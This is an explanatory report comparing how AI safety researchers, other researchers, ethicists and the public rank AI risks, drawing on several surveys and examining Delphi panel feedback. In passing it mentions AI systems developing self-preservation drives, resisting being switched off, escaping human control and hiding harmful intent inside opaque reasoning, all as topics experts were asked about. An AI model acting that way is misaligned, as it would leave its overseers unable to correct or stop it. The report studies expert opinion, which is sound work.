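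The blog post's title overstates this result. Three per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry, but others may have worried about it and named something else. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because somebody who believes that can still name disinformation first, since it is already happening.

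Neither survey shows what ethicists think. Grace and colleagues recruited from general AI venues such as NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI ethics has its own top venues. A survey that leaves these out reaches ethicists only if they also publish in the general venues. Some do, and Mitchell was invited, but she ignored the invitation.

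The closest evidence on ethics and law comes from the European panels of 2019 and 2024, which both had discrimination among their top three answers. Of the 22 people on the 2024 panel, eight were academics in AI governance, law and ethics, and most of the others worked for think tanks or EU institutions. When Ojanen and colleagues also asked this panel how AI would affect society over the next two decades, only four people (18 per cent) expected extreme risks. This fits the stereotype, but the questions may have produced part of the pattern. The organisers asked one panel about ethical and human rights issues and the other about risks to democracy, and a safety researcher might have given similar answers to those questions.

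There is even less evidence about social scientists and security specialists, because none of these surveys reports them as separate groups. The 272-expert study recorded who claimed to know about weapons and cyberattacks, but this doesn't identify the security specialists, since a policy analyst could claim that knowledge too.

### How far apart are safety researchers and other AI researchers?

One survey does separate safety researchers from their colleagues. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, collected answers from 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in AI. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are the mean ratings for seven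 of the statements, slightly shortened:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 3.13 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 2.98 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.54 |
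| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 3.34 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 3.92 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.39 |

The published percentages and averages fit a safety group of only seven or eight people, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the survey. With so few people, a gap of less than about one point could easily be due to chance. The gaps in the first four rows are larger than that, but those in the last two are not.

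The groups gave similar answers on the last row, a technical prediction central to many arguments about catastrophe. They differed much more over whether people could switch off an advanced system. An engineer may expect such a system to have a drive to preserve itself and still think that somebody can always switch it off. If control is the main disagreement, a panel would learn more from asking about it than from asking for another probability of disaster.

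The wording of the statements also matters. Forty-three per cent of all participants agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a danger can be both exaggerated and real, but a questionnaire with only one of the statements would make these people look like either sceptics or worriers, depending on which it included.

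### Five explanations

Experts in different fields might rank risks differently because they know different things, define harm differently, consider different time periods, hold different values, or entered their field because they were already worried. Organisers can address differences in knowledge by circulating evidence, but evidence won't settle differences in values. Experiments in these surveys have tested only the explanations based on knowledge and definitions of harm, and neither experiment compared disciplines.

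Field favours differences in knowledge as the explanation. Sixty-three per cent of participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Participants more familiar with it were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. The contrast was sharper for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems more capable than people. Fifteen per cent of those who knew the concept well thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

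This doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because worried people have more reason to read about them. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half the participants expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, although most of them barely knew the name for the argument. The safety researchers, in turn, knew slightly less about machine learning itself.

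Field tested the explanation by giving each participant one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about AI or technology in general, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the argument, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 per text. A better experiment would assign researchers at random to a course lasting several weeks. Safety researchers would also study the evidence on discrimination, to test whether their ranking changes too.

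Experts clearly define harm differently. One of Field's participants, when asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, said that people attribute it to rogue AI rather than to slow damage to society, such as growing inequality or fake news that undermines a common view of the world. This person could rank "catastrophic risk" as high as any safety researcher does but mean something different by it.

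Grace and colleagues found that the way a risk is defined can strongly affect estimates of its probability. They asked some respondents for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others for the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10 per cent, even though the second event is a special case of the first and can't be more likely. Each person saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent. But the difference between the two medians was as large as any difference between groups that the researchers reported for extinction.

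In another experiment, Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers whether society should give AI safety research more priority. For some respondents, the examples of such research included work on bias. Overall, 70 per cent wanted more priority, and support was about the same with and without the added example. These researchers don't seem to care whether "safety" includes a topic usually associated with ethics, though some may not have noticed one extra example in a list.

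The evidence on time horizons is mixed. Safety researchers in Field's survey firmly rejected the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about, while academics were roughly neutral. This fits the idea that people rank a danger low when they think it is distant. But people who expect AGI aren't necessarily anxious about it. In the UCL survey, according to Tech Brew (2025), those who believed AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. By contrast, Field's safety researchers were more inclined than others to think that today's methods could produce AGI, but most of them wanted it "eventually, but not soon". The two results aren't strictly comparable, because "inevitable" may not mean "soon".

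Organisers could test this explanation with little extra work by asking experts from several fields to rank the same risks over two, ten and thirty years. If the experts agreed when considering the same period, differences in time horizon would explain their disagreement. The World Economic Forum's survey used two horizons, but its published rankings don't compare disciplines.

The effect of values is harder to isolate. A lawyer may give priority to individual rights where a safety researcher counts expected deaths. Saeri and colleagues consider their panel's disagreement over who is exposed to a risk largely factual, so better evidence could resolve it, and the disagreement over who is responsible largely a matter of values. In Field's survey, safety researchers' average agreement with a statement about the possible welfare of AI systems was a full point higher than academics'. The paper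 nevertheless describes support for the statement as similar across groups. With such a small group, a gap of that size is only borderline evidence of a real difference.

An employer can also influence what looks like a value judgement. Tech Brew reports that 25 per cent of industry researchers in the UCL survey wanted companies to be free to train AI on any publicly available data. Academics were closer to the general public, at 20 per cent, and were even more likely than the public to insist on the creator's permission. Employers have less money directly at stake in the question of extinction, and Grace and colleagues found the same median estimate of its probability, 5 per cent, in universities and in industry.

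Researchers could isolate differences in values by asking experts from each field to rank invented risks with fixed probabilities and numbers of victims. Since everyone would have the same facts, any consistent difference between fields would have to come from how experts weigh the harms. None of the surveys here did this.

That leaves selection into the field. Few people become safety researchers by accident, and somebody who thinks AI might kill everyone has an obvious reason to choose the job. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, people who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction a median probability of 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought little. The researchers warn that thinking may improve a forecast, but that concern may also be what makes people think. (One of their tables shows a far larger gap on a related question,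 but it conflicts with the medians in another table, so it is safer to ignore it.)

Selection and knowledge would produce the same difference between established researchers, so a single survey can't separate their effects. A study that followed students could, by checking whether those who later go into safety were already more worried before they specialised. If they were, selection explains at least part of the gap. If they started out like everybody else and diverged as they learned, knowledge or the influence of colleagues is the better explanation.

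### Do extreme risks crowd out present harms?

The disagreement matters beyond the panel because some researchers think one side gets too much attention. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a later paper on the UCL survey, that a few powerful voices dominate public debate, which therefore tends to highlight extreme promises and threats. This claim supports the argument that attention to extreme risks displaces attention to present harms, because legislators have limited time and funders have limited money. A committee that spends a year on extinction has less time for people denied loans by faulty software. An AI company might welcome a focus on extinction, since rules for future systems cost it less today than liability for its current products.

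The reply is that extreme and present harms often share causes and remedies. Grace and colleagues give the example of AI systems whose reasoning nobody can interpret, which can hide an unjust bias against a group of people or, in a much more capable system, a deliberate attempt to cause harm. Saeri and colleagues point out that one model can generate disinformation, help with cyberattacks and speed up weapons development, so a safeguard built into the model may reduce several risks at once. Competitive pressure on developers is another shared cause.

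Both arguments are partly right, because how much the two agendas compete depends on the measure. A law that makes developers liable for harm would cover both biased and dangerous systems, but a filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen wouldn't help someone denied a loan by a biased system. Even if some measures serve both agendas, one agenda can still displace the other if the money goes to measures that serve only that one.

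The surveys offer little evidence about who is right. Large majorities of machine-learning researchers expressed concern about engineered viruses and about inequality, so worry about one doesn't seem to exclude worry about the other. However, respondents could rate both risks highly without having to choose how to divide money between them. The UCL result suggests that talk of extinction has not come to dominate researchers' own worries, but it could still displace attention to present harms in parliaments and newspapers. Detecting this would require checking whether spending and legislative time on present harms fall when attention to extreme risks rises, or randomly assigning people different articles to read and then asking them to divide a fixed budget.

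### What a pooled average hides

Across all of Field's participants, the mean rating for "catastrophic risks are overstated" was 3.13, almost exactly neutral. The safety researchers decisively rejected the statement, but there were so few of them that they barely affected the mean. If the panel had been half safety researchers and half academics, and their opinions had stayed the same, the mean would have been 2.42 and the panel would have appeared to reject the statement.

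Field concludes from the survey that experts fall into two worldviews, seeing AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. The evidence for two distinct camps is weaker than this suggests, because it consists mainly of correlations between beliefs, which would also appear if people were spread evenly between the two extremes. Many participants thought the risks were both overstated and worth researchers' concern, which doesn't fit neatly into either camp. In the larger survey by Grace and colleagues, 64 per cent gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI.

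Reporting a panel's results by discipline would show whether the disciplines disagree. For each risk, organisers could publish the number of respondents from each discipline, their average answer and the spread of their answers, and show the disciplines' rankings side by side. A chart of all the individual answers would also help, because experts may disagree within a discipline rather than between disciplines. Organisers who want to report results this way need to recruit enough people from each discipline at the start, partly because an average of two people's answers may reveal who they are.

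Anyone comparing disciplines should also check whether some other difference between the groups explains the result. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave extinction a median probability of 10 per cent, while those educated in North America or Europe gave it 5 per cent. If one field has more members educated in Asia than another, the two will seem to disagree even if their training makes no difference.

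Few studies report enough detail to compare disciplines. Field separates safety researchers, academics and industry staff, but has no category for ethicists or lawyers. Grace and colleagues compare respondents by whether they were in universities or industry, the region where they were educated, and how much they had thought about the subject. Ojanen and colleagues report how many people came from each group, but pool their votes on the main risks. Saeri and colleagues sought a mix of technical, policy, risk-management and ethics expertise, but their table of participants shows region, employer, gender and the risks people knew about, not discipline.

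Experts' self-reported knowledge of particular risks could serve as a rough substitute for their discipline. In the 272-expert study, 125 people claimed knowledge of AI systems that pursue their own goals, and 100 claimed knowledge of discrimination. An analyst could use the public data to compare the top three concerns of people who claimed only one of these areas with those of people who claimed only the other. The comparison would leave out everyone who claimed both, who may be best able to weigh one risk against the other.

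## Do experts and the public rank AI risks differently?

Most people whom AI could harm are not experts in any field. Surveys of AI researchers and the general public that used the same questions suggest that the researchers are much less worried about AI overall. The two groups still rank the risks in a broadly similar order, with some large exceptions.

### What makes a risk seem large

Psychologists compared expert and lay views of risk long before anyone surveyed people about AI. Paul Slovic (*Perception of risk*, Science, 1987) and others found that lay people consider the expected number of deaths, but also whether they dread a hazard, whether it is new to them and whether they can control it.

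In one study, people scored how risky each of 30 hazards was, then rated each hazard on qualities such as how voluntary, familiar and dreadful it seemed. Nuclear power was at or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays also involve radiation, but people saw them as more voluntary, more familiar and less dreadful, and scored them as less risky. Across all 30 hazards, dread ratings were closely related to risk scores. This doesn't prove that dread raises risk scores, since people may come to dread whatever they already think is dangerous.

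Researchers disagree about whether such results show mistakes. *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a Nieman Reports guide for journalists, attributes an "excessive fear" of substances that cause cancer partly to dread. It also notes that people tend to fear plane crashes more than heart disease, which kills far more of them. But someone who knows the death rates may still, without making any factual error, think deaths are worse when hundreds of people die at once or when the victims had no say in the risk.

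Giving people the correct death rates and asking them to rank the hazards again would help show whether ignorance or values explains the difference. If their rankings changed, ignorance explained at least part of it; if not, values would be the more likely explanation.

AI is new, hard to understand and difficult to avoid, all qualities that make a hazard seem large. In a 2024 US survey, 59 per cent of adults said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. High public concern about AI would therefore be unsurprising even if the public expected it to kill very few people.

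### How worried, and about what?

That figure comes from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report on two surveys. One covered a representative sample of 5,410 US adults in August 2024, and the other covered 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States and had written papers for, or spoken at, one of 21 AI conferences. Some of these conferences covered ethics, policy and social science, so the group included more than engineers.

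The two groups felt very differently about AI in general. Among the public, 51 per cent were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, compared with 15 per cent of the experts. When the researchers asked about particular risks, the gap ranged from 31 points to nothing:

| Extremely or very concerned about | US adults | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
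| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job losses | 56% | 25% |

Both groups also worried about impersonation and data misuse. About two-thirds of the experts were highly concerned about impersonation and 60 per cent about data misuse, and both shares were higher among the public.

Reports on surveys of experts and the public often conflate how worried each group is with how each group ranks the risks. If the public scored its concern about every risk one point higher than experts did, the public would be more worried, but both groups would rank the risks in the same order.

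Here, both groups worried most about inaccurate information, impersonation and data misuse, but they ranked the lower risks differently. Experts were much less worried about jobs than about bias, while the public was about equally worried about jobs, bias and the loss of human connection. The public was not more worried than experts about every risk, as experts were slightly more worried about inaccurate information.

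Experts were less worried about jobs partly because fewer of them expected losses. Thirty-nine per cent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 64 per cent of the public. But more experts than members of the public expected fewer jobs for truck drivers (62 per cent compared with 33 per cent).

### Comparing 71 scenarios

A German study allows a closer look at the order because it covers many more risks. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. The researchers wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, and each participant rated a random 15. The ratings covered how likely the scenario was, how risky it was for the participant personally, how useful it was,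 and whether it would be good or bad overall. (A question about the risk to society gave such similar answers that the researchers left it out of the analysis.)

They converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. The average risk score was 19 among experts and 35 among the public, so the experts again had the lower level of concern. Sorting the published averages gives each group's order, shown here for ten of the scenarios:

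| In ten years, AI ... | Experts' risk score | Experts' rank | Public's risk score | Public's rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is misused by criminals | 78 | 1st | 68 | 1st |
| determines warfare | 72 | 3rd | 66 | 3rd |
| independently writes news | 70 | 4th | 50 | 14th |
| supervises our private life | 65 | 6th | 67 | 2nd |
| prefers certain groups of people | 62 | 7th | 38 | 35th |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 16th | 49 | 18th |
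| can no longer be controlled by humans | 44 | 18th | 57 | 8th |
| administers justice in legal matters | 40 | 21st | 65 | 4th |
| destroys humanity | 31 | 23rd | 42 | 28th |
| is more intelligent than humans | 16 | 41st | 49 | 16th |

Across all 71 scenarios, the correlation between experts' and the public's risk scores is about 0.80. Brauner and colleagues don't report this figure, but it can be calculated from their averages. They report correlations of 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for whether a scenario would be good or bad.

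Experts and the public agree partly because the list includes scenarios that hardly anyone fears, such as AI being humorous. Among the 14 scenarios that the public scored above 50, the correlation drops to about 0.5. An organisation choosing between serious risks can therefore expect more disagreement than the overall correlation suggests.

Experts gave nine of their own ten highest-risk scenarios a higher risk score than the public did. Their average score was still lower than the public's, mainly because they saw so little danger in the more benign scenarios. For example, they gave "AI explains its decisions" a risk score of −51, while the public gave it 11.

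The experts' ranks are rough. Each expert rated 15 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated any one of them, and chance alone could easily move a scenario's average by 20 points or more. The gap between experts and the public on machines more intelligent than humans is probably real, but the gaps on justice and the preference for certain groups are borderline. How likely a scenario seemed probably affected the scores too, since both groups rated "destroys humanity" as less risky than "independently writes news".

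Experts and the public gave job losses almost the same risk score, though experts thought large losses were more likely. But when asked whether the destruction of many jobs would be good or bad, experts averaged 3, almost neutral, while the public averaged −34. The disagreement seems to be more about what matters, or who would be harmed, than about what will happen.

### When "expert" means risk specialist

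The experts in both of these studies research or build AI, or study its effects. In AXA's survey of global risks, "experts" are people who deal with risk in their work, and most of them are employees of the insurer. According to Ipsos' *AXA Future risks survey 2025* (2025), AXA sent the link for the previous edition to its own community of experts, and most of those from outside the company were clients and brokers.

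These risk specialists are no less concerned about AI than the public. In 2026, they ranked it first, while the 24,000 members of the public whom AXA surveyed in 19 countries ranked it second. Infobae reports that 65 per cent of the experts and 67 per cent of the public felt vulnerable to AI in their daily lives. The two groups also gave nearly the same reasons for worrying about it, with human rights, bias and the misuse of data ahead of jobs. The comparison is loose because the public came from fewer countries than the experts, but it doesn't support the idea that experts in general are less worried than the public.

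Many Spaniards may feel vulnerable to AI even though they rank it below other risks, but the evidence depends on who was counted. According to El Español's *Los riesgos ligados a la IA y el cambio climático* (2026), Spaniards ranked AI only eighth, yet 75 per cent felt vulnerable to it, compared with 67 per cent worldwide. Both could be true if Spaniards worry more about most risks. However, Infobae's account suggests that AXA calculated these percentages only among people who had chosen AI as a top risk. If so, the 75 per cent describes only the minority who chose AI and is weak evidence about Spaniards as a whole.

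### Why the groups differ

AI researchers and the public differ most clearly in how much benefit they expect from AI. In the US survey, 76 per cent of experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public. In Germany, people who saw more benefit in AI also tended to see less risk, and the link was stronger among the public (a correlation of −0.64) than among experts (−0.30). Brauner and colleagues suspect that people adjust one judgement to fit the other because they find it uncomfortable to think of something as both useful and dangerous. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which uses the same German public data, reports that expected benefits influenced people's overall view of AI more than risks did.

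Experts have also had better experiences with AI. Nearly all of those in the US survey had used a chatbot, and 61 per cent of these users had found it extremely or very helpful. Only a third of the public had used one, and a third of those users found it that helpful. Experience of harm is harder to trace because people often don't know when AI is involved. Seventy-nine per cent of the experts thought people in the United States interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27 per cent of adults said they did. Someone refused a loan by a biased system may blame the bank without learning that a computer made the decision. Hurricane damage, by contrast, is obvious, and Brauner and colleagues note that experts and the public often agree about hurricane risk, particularly in places where it is high.

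Distrust of institutions explains little of the gap in the United States, because the experts share most of that distrust. Fifty-nine per cent of the public and 55 per cent of the experts had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 and 53 per cent respectively had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. AXA's risk specialists were more distrustful than the public. In the 2025 survey, 33 per cent of the public considered the authorities ready for AI risks, according to Ipsos, compared with 11 per cent of the risk specialists, according to L'ADN.

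The experts' own jobs may influence their views too. Sixty per cent of those at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39 per cent of those in business. But university researchers also build careers on AI, so comparing them with company staff can't show the full effect of having a stake in it. The German experts were less likely than the public to see AI as a threat to their own professional future, which may be one reason they were so relaxed about other people's jobs.

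Gender can't explain all of the gap between experts and the public, although men are more enthusiastic about AI than women and most AI experts are men. In the US survey, 36 per cent of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22 per cent of men among the public.

A common proposal is to teach people more about AI, and *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that this may reduce their fears. But the evidence is mixed, and Brauner and colleagues cite research in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. Teaching people about the technology is also unlikely to change how harmful they think losing their job would be.

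### Should public rankings influence official priorities?

Officials have good reason to consult the public whenever a ranking depends on values. An AI researcher may know better than a cashier how soon shops will replace their staff, but has no special authority on how much that matters compared with a loss of privacy. The people who would suffer the harm also deserve a say in which harms their government tackles first. Slovic argued that well-intended policies may fail if officials don't understand how people respond to risk.

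The case against following the public's ranking relies mainly on the public's mistakes about facts. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a 1987 study in which experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon, a radioactive gas, and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. In opinion polls from around then, the public put chemical waste and water pollution first and indoor air pollution much lower. If the experts were right about the harm, an agency that followed the polls would have spent its money on more visible but less dangerous problems and left people exposed to radon.

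Public concern can also grow out of proportion to the harm. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why risks that technical experts consider minor often cause great alarm. They looked at how hazards interact with psychology, society and culture. But they pointed out that such alarm can substantially affect society and the economy, so officials can't ignore it.

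A third of US adults were unsure whether AI would do them more good or harm, which is another reason for caution. Priorities also vary within the public. L'ADN reports that jobs were the main reason for concern among people under 35 in AXA's survey, although human rights, bias and data misuse came first overall.

An official deciding how strictly to regulate AI as a whole needs to know how concerned people are overall, while one deciding which risk to tackle first needs to know how they rank the risks. Although AI researchers and the US public differed greatly in their overall concern, majorities of both groups worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far (about 60 per cent of the public and 56 per cent of the experts).

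One compromise is to ask experts how likely and how large each harm is, and to ask the public how much each kind of harm matters. This would suit the German disagreement about jobs, where the two groups saw a similar risk but judged the outcome differently. Experts would still make a value judgement when they choose which harms to estimate. To learn the public's priorities, officials could give a representative group the experts' estimates and ask its members to divide a fixed budget among the harms.

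## Does feedback between rounds improve judgement or only produce agreement?

Anyone who passes experts' estimates on to officials or the public needs to know how the experts arrived at them. By the last round of a Delphi study, most of the experts have seen what the rest of the panel thinks. This may have corrected their mistakes, or it may have drawn them towards the middle of the panel's range for reasons unrelated to the risk.

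Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 5, 10, 15, 28 and 32 per cent. The organisers report the median, 15, to the panel, and everyone moves halfway towards it, to 10, 12.5, 15, 21.5 and 23.5. The range has halved, from 27 points to 13.5. After another round like this, every answer is within five points of the median, and the organisers can announce a consensus. But the median is still 15, so if the true chance is 30 per cent, the panel's answer is as wrong as it was at the start.

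The mean gets worse, falling from 18 to 16.5, because the two high estimates had further to fall than the two low ones had to rise. A study that reports means, as the 272-expert study does for severity, could therefore publish a lower figure after feedback even though nobody has learned anything about the risk.

### Anchoring, conformity and groupthink

Anchoring means being drawn towards a number one has already seen, even if it is a poor guide to the answer. Conformity means changing an answer to match other people's. In groupthink, members of a close group care more about staying united than about being right. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, cite the failed Bay of Pigs invasion and the Challenger space shuttle explosion as examples of what groupthink can lead to.

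People conform mainly because they want to fit in or because they take other people's agreement as evidence. Anonymity mostly helps with the wish to fit in, since nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public, though *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2015) claims only that it "may reduce" social pressures. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that both kinds of pressure survive in Delphi studies. For example, removing names from comments does not remove a confident tone, and they suggest that panellists may treat confidence as a sign of status even though it is a poor sign of expertise.

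Anonymity doesn't reduce anchoring, because the group's median pulls experts' estimates toward it just as strongly when they don't know who produced it. Anonymity should weaken groupthink, since strangers have no unity to protect, but it can't remove assumptions that the experts already share.

It is often sensible to treat agreement as evidence. Someone who put a risk at 5 per cent and learns that nine capable colleagues put it above 20 per cent has good reason to reconsider. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they all relied on the same paper, and no one can tell from a median whether they did.

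Panellists can also change their answers without changing their minds. *The Delphi Technique as Forecasting* (2014), a blog post summarising research on the method, mentions a study that measured panellists' agreement after the group had finished. The study found little extra agreement, which suggests that they had adjusted their estimates to fit the group but kept their own opinions.

### What the experiments found

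The main review of the evidence, Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), is fairly favourable to Delphi. It compared Delphi with statistical groups, in which people answer alone and the experimenter combines their answers. Delphi did better in 12 studies, worse in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five comparisons, worse in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods.

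The comparison with statistical groups matters most here, because those groups get no feedback. Twelve wins to two is a good sign that Delphi's extra rounds can improve accuracy. But the count doesn't show how large the improvement was or whether other people's answers caused it. Panellists might do better the second time because they have had longer to think. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020), a study of medical surveys, found that having time to reflect and seeing other participants' scores both contributed to score changes. Separating the two effects requires a control group that answers twice without feedback in between.

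Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory Delphi differs in important ways from the original idea. Many experimenters simplified the feedback or used panellists unlike the specialists recruited for real studies. Specialists who exchange reasons may gain more from feedback than students who see only an average, but they may also defend their positions more strongly. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published alongside the review, notes that there were few validation studies and that these often left out the relevant conditions.

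In the 1970s, Sackman criticized Delphi's methods more than its results. In *Delphi Critique*, he judged it by the standards that the American Psychological Association and other professional bodies had set for experiments and opinion questionnaires. Olaf Helmer called this a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses in 1975. Later tests of accuracy are evidence against dismissing Delphi entirely, but they don't address Sackman's complaint about badly designed questionnaires, since panel members can agree on an answer even if they understood the question differently.

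Other experiments show how feedback can influence people without making them more accurate. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, groups revised their answers to multiple-choice questions after seeing only a summary of the members' answers. Social influence was substantial even though the questions had correct answers and participants had an incentive to admit when they didn't know.

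Bolger and colleagues tested how willing people were to change their minds when the majority disagreed with them. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Each person gave an answer, a reason and a level of confidence. They then saw 6 to 18 answers with reasons, which the researchers had prepared from an earlier survey of 30 people. In every case, two-thirds of these answers contradicted the participant's own.

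People changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly balanced, so accuracy did not improve overall. On one question, changes for the worse clearly outnumbered improvements.

This result is weaker evidence about ordinary Delphi studies than it seems. Everyone, including the people who were right, saw a majority that disagreed with them, so the number of opposing answers gave no clue to the truth and only the reasons could help. In a normal panel, the majority's position carries some information, and people can move part of the way towards it, which a yes-or-no question doesn't allow. Bolger and colleagues point out that opinions usually change much more in real Delphi studies.

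The result also contains a faint sign of learning. Most first answers were correct. If, for example, 65 out of 100 were right and five of each kind changed, then 14 per cent of the wrong answers changed, compared with 8 per cent of the right ones. People were therefore probably more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but not by enough to make the group more accurate.

Asking panellists whether the process worked is no substitute for such tests, because their answers may show only whether they enjoyed it. *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2011) found that participants preferred talking in person to communicating by computer, and saw face-to-face meetings as cooperative and effective.

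### Who has to move?

Delphi can make a panel more accurate if the less informed members change their answers more than the informed ones. Bolger and colleagues trace this idea to Dalkey, who thought that the truth, among other things, could pull opinions towards it. Members who know the subject well should be confident enough to keep their answers, and those who were guessing should change theirs when they see a better argument.

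Suppose again that the true chance is 30 per cent, and that of the five experts in the earlier example, only the two who said 28 and 32 know the subject well.

| What happens after feedback | Answers | Median | Mean | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5, 10, 15, 28, 32 | 15 | 18 | 27 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the median | 10, 12.5, 15, 21.5, 23.5 | 15 | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| The less informed move halfway to the truth | 17.5, 20, 22.5, 28, 32 | 22.5 | 24 | 14.5 |
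| The informed move halfway to the median | 5, 10, 15, 21.5, 23.5 | 15 | 15 | 18.5 |

The range of answers shrinks in every case where someone changes their answer, but the panel becomes more accurate only when the less informed members follow the better argument. Agreement is slightly greater when everyone drifts towards the median, so a reader who judged the panels only by how much their answers converged would trust the wrong one.

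The theory depends on confidence tracking knowledge. Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011), in *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, studied people forecasting Australian rules football, and the results supported the idea that less confident forecasters change their opinions more. In the 2023 experiment, however, less confident people were no more likely to change their answers. Even if less confident people do change their answers more, accuracy improves only if the confident people are right, and Burgman and colleagues found in their workshops that experts' self-ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy.

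A stake in the outcome can also make people stubborn. In a Delphi study of farming and forestry policy, the majority's position encouraged panellists to change their answers, but interest-group representatives held on to theirs more than others did. If the same happened on an AI panel, a company's representatives could pull the result towards their position just by refusing to move while everyone else compromised.

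Feedback can fail to improve judgement even when every panellist is honest and open-minded. An employee of an AI company may know from unpublished tests that a danger is real, but be unable to disclose those tests. The rest of the panel then sees an unusually high rating with a weak reason, and has no good grounds for following it, even though it came from the most informed person.

*Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*, by Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005), examines how the majority, expertise and confidence influence who changes their mind. Organisers of AI studies need to separate the same three influences, because movement towards people with relevant knowledge is better evidence of learning than movement towards the largest group or the most confident panellists.

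In most experiments, researchers can check whether a revised judgement is better because they know the answer or soon will. Even then, a lucky goal can make a good football forecast wrong, so the football researchers compared the forecasts with sports pundits' expectations instead of the match results. Researchers on AI risk could similarly compare a panel's judgements with those of a second panel, provided the second didn't share the first's mistakes.

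Success at guessing facts or forecasting events also doesn't show that a panel judges well on the parts of a ranking that rest on values. On those parts, feedback may still help panellists understand each other and settle on a position they can all defend.

### What the 272 experts saw

Saeri and colleagues report that panellists in the 272-expert study saw histograms of the ratings as well as a median, and could read other panellists' comments with summaries above them. The summary on a sample page is labelled "AI-Generated". When the experts returned, the form already contained their earlier answers, so they didn't have to enter everything again.

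A histogram is better feedback than a median because it can reveal two opposing camps. But its tallest bar may still work as an anchor, and experts can see how unusual their own answers are. To test for this, an analyst could check whether people moved towards the tallest bar, and whether they moved further when it stood out more. Movement towards the middle wouldn't be enough evidence, because someone who carelessly gave an extreme answer would probably give a more moderate one the next time, even without feedback.

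The comments give experts reasons to weigh, but the people who write them may differ from those who don't. On the sample page, about AI systems that pursue their own goals, the "Reasoning" category contains 12 comments, although 125 panellists claimed to know about that risk. If the commenters were unusually worried or unusually sceptical, their arguments would misrepresent the panel's views. An analyst could look for risks where the comments leaned one way and the ratings another, then check which the later answers followed.

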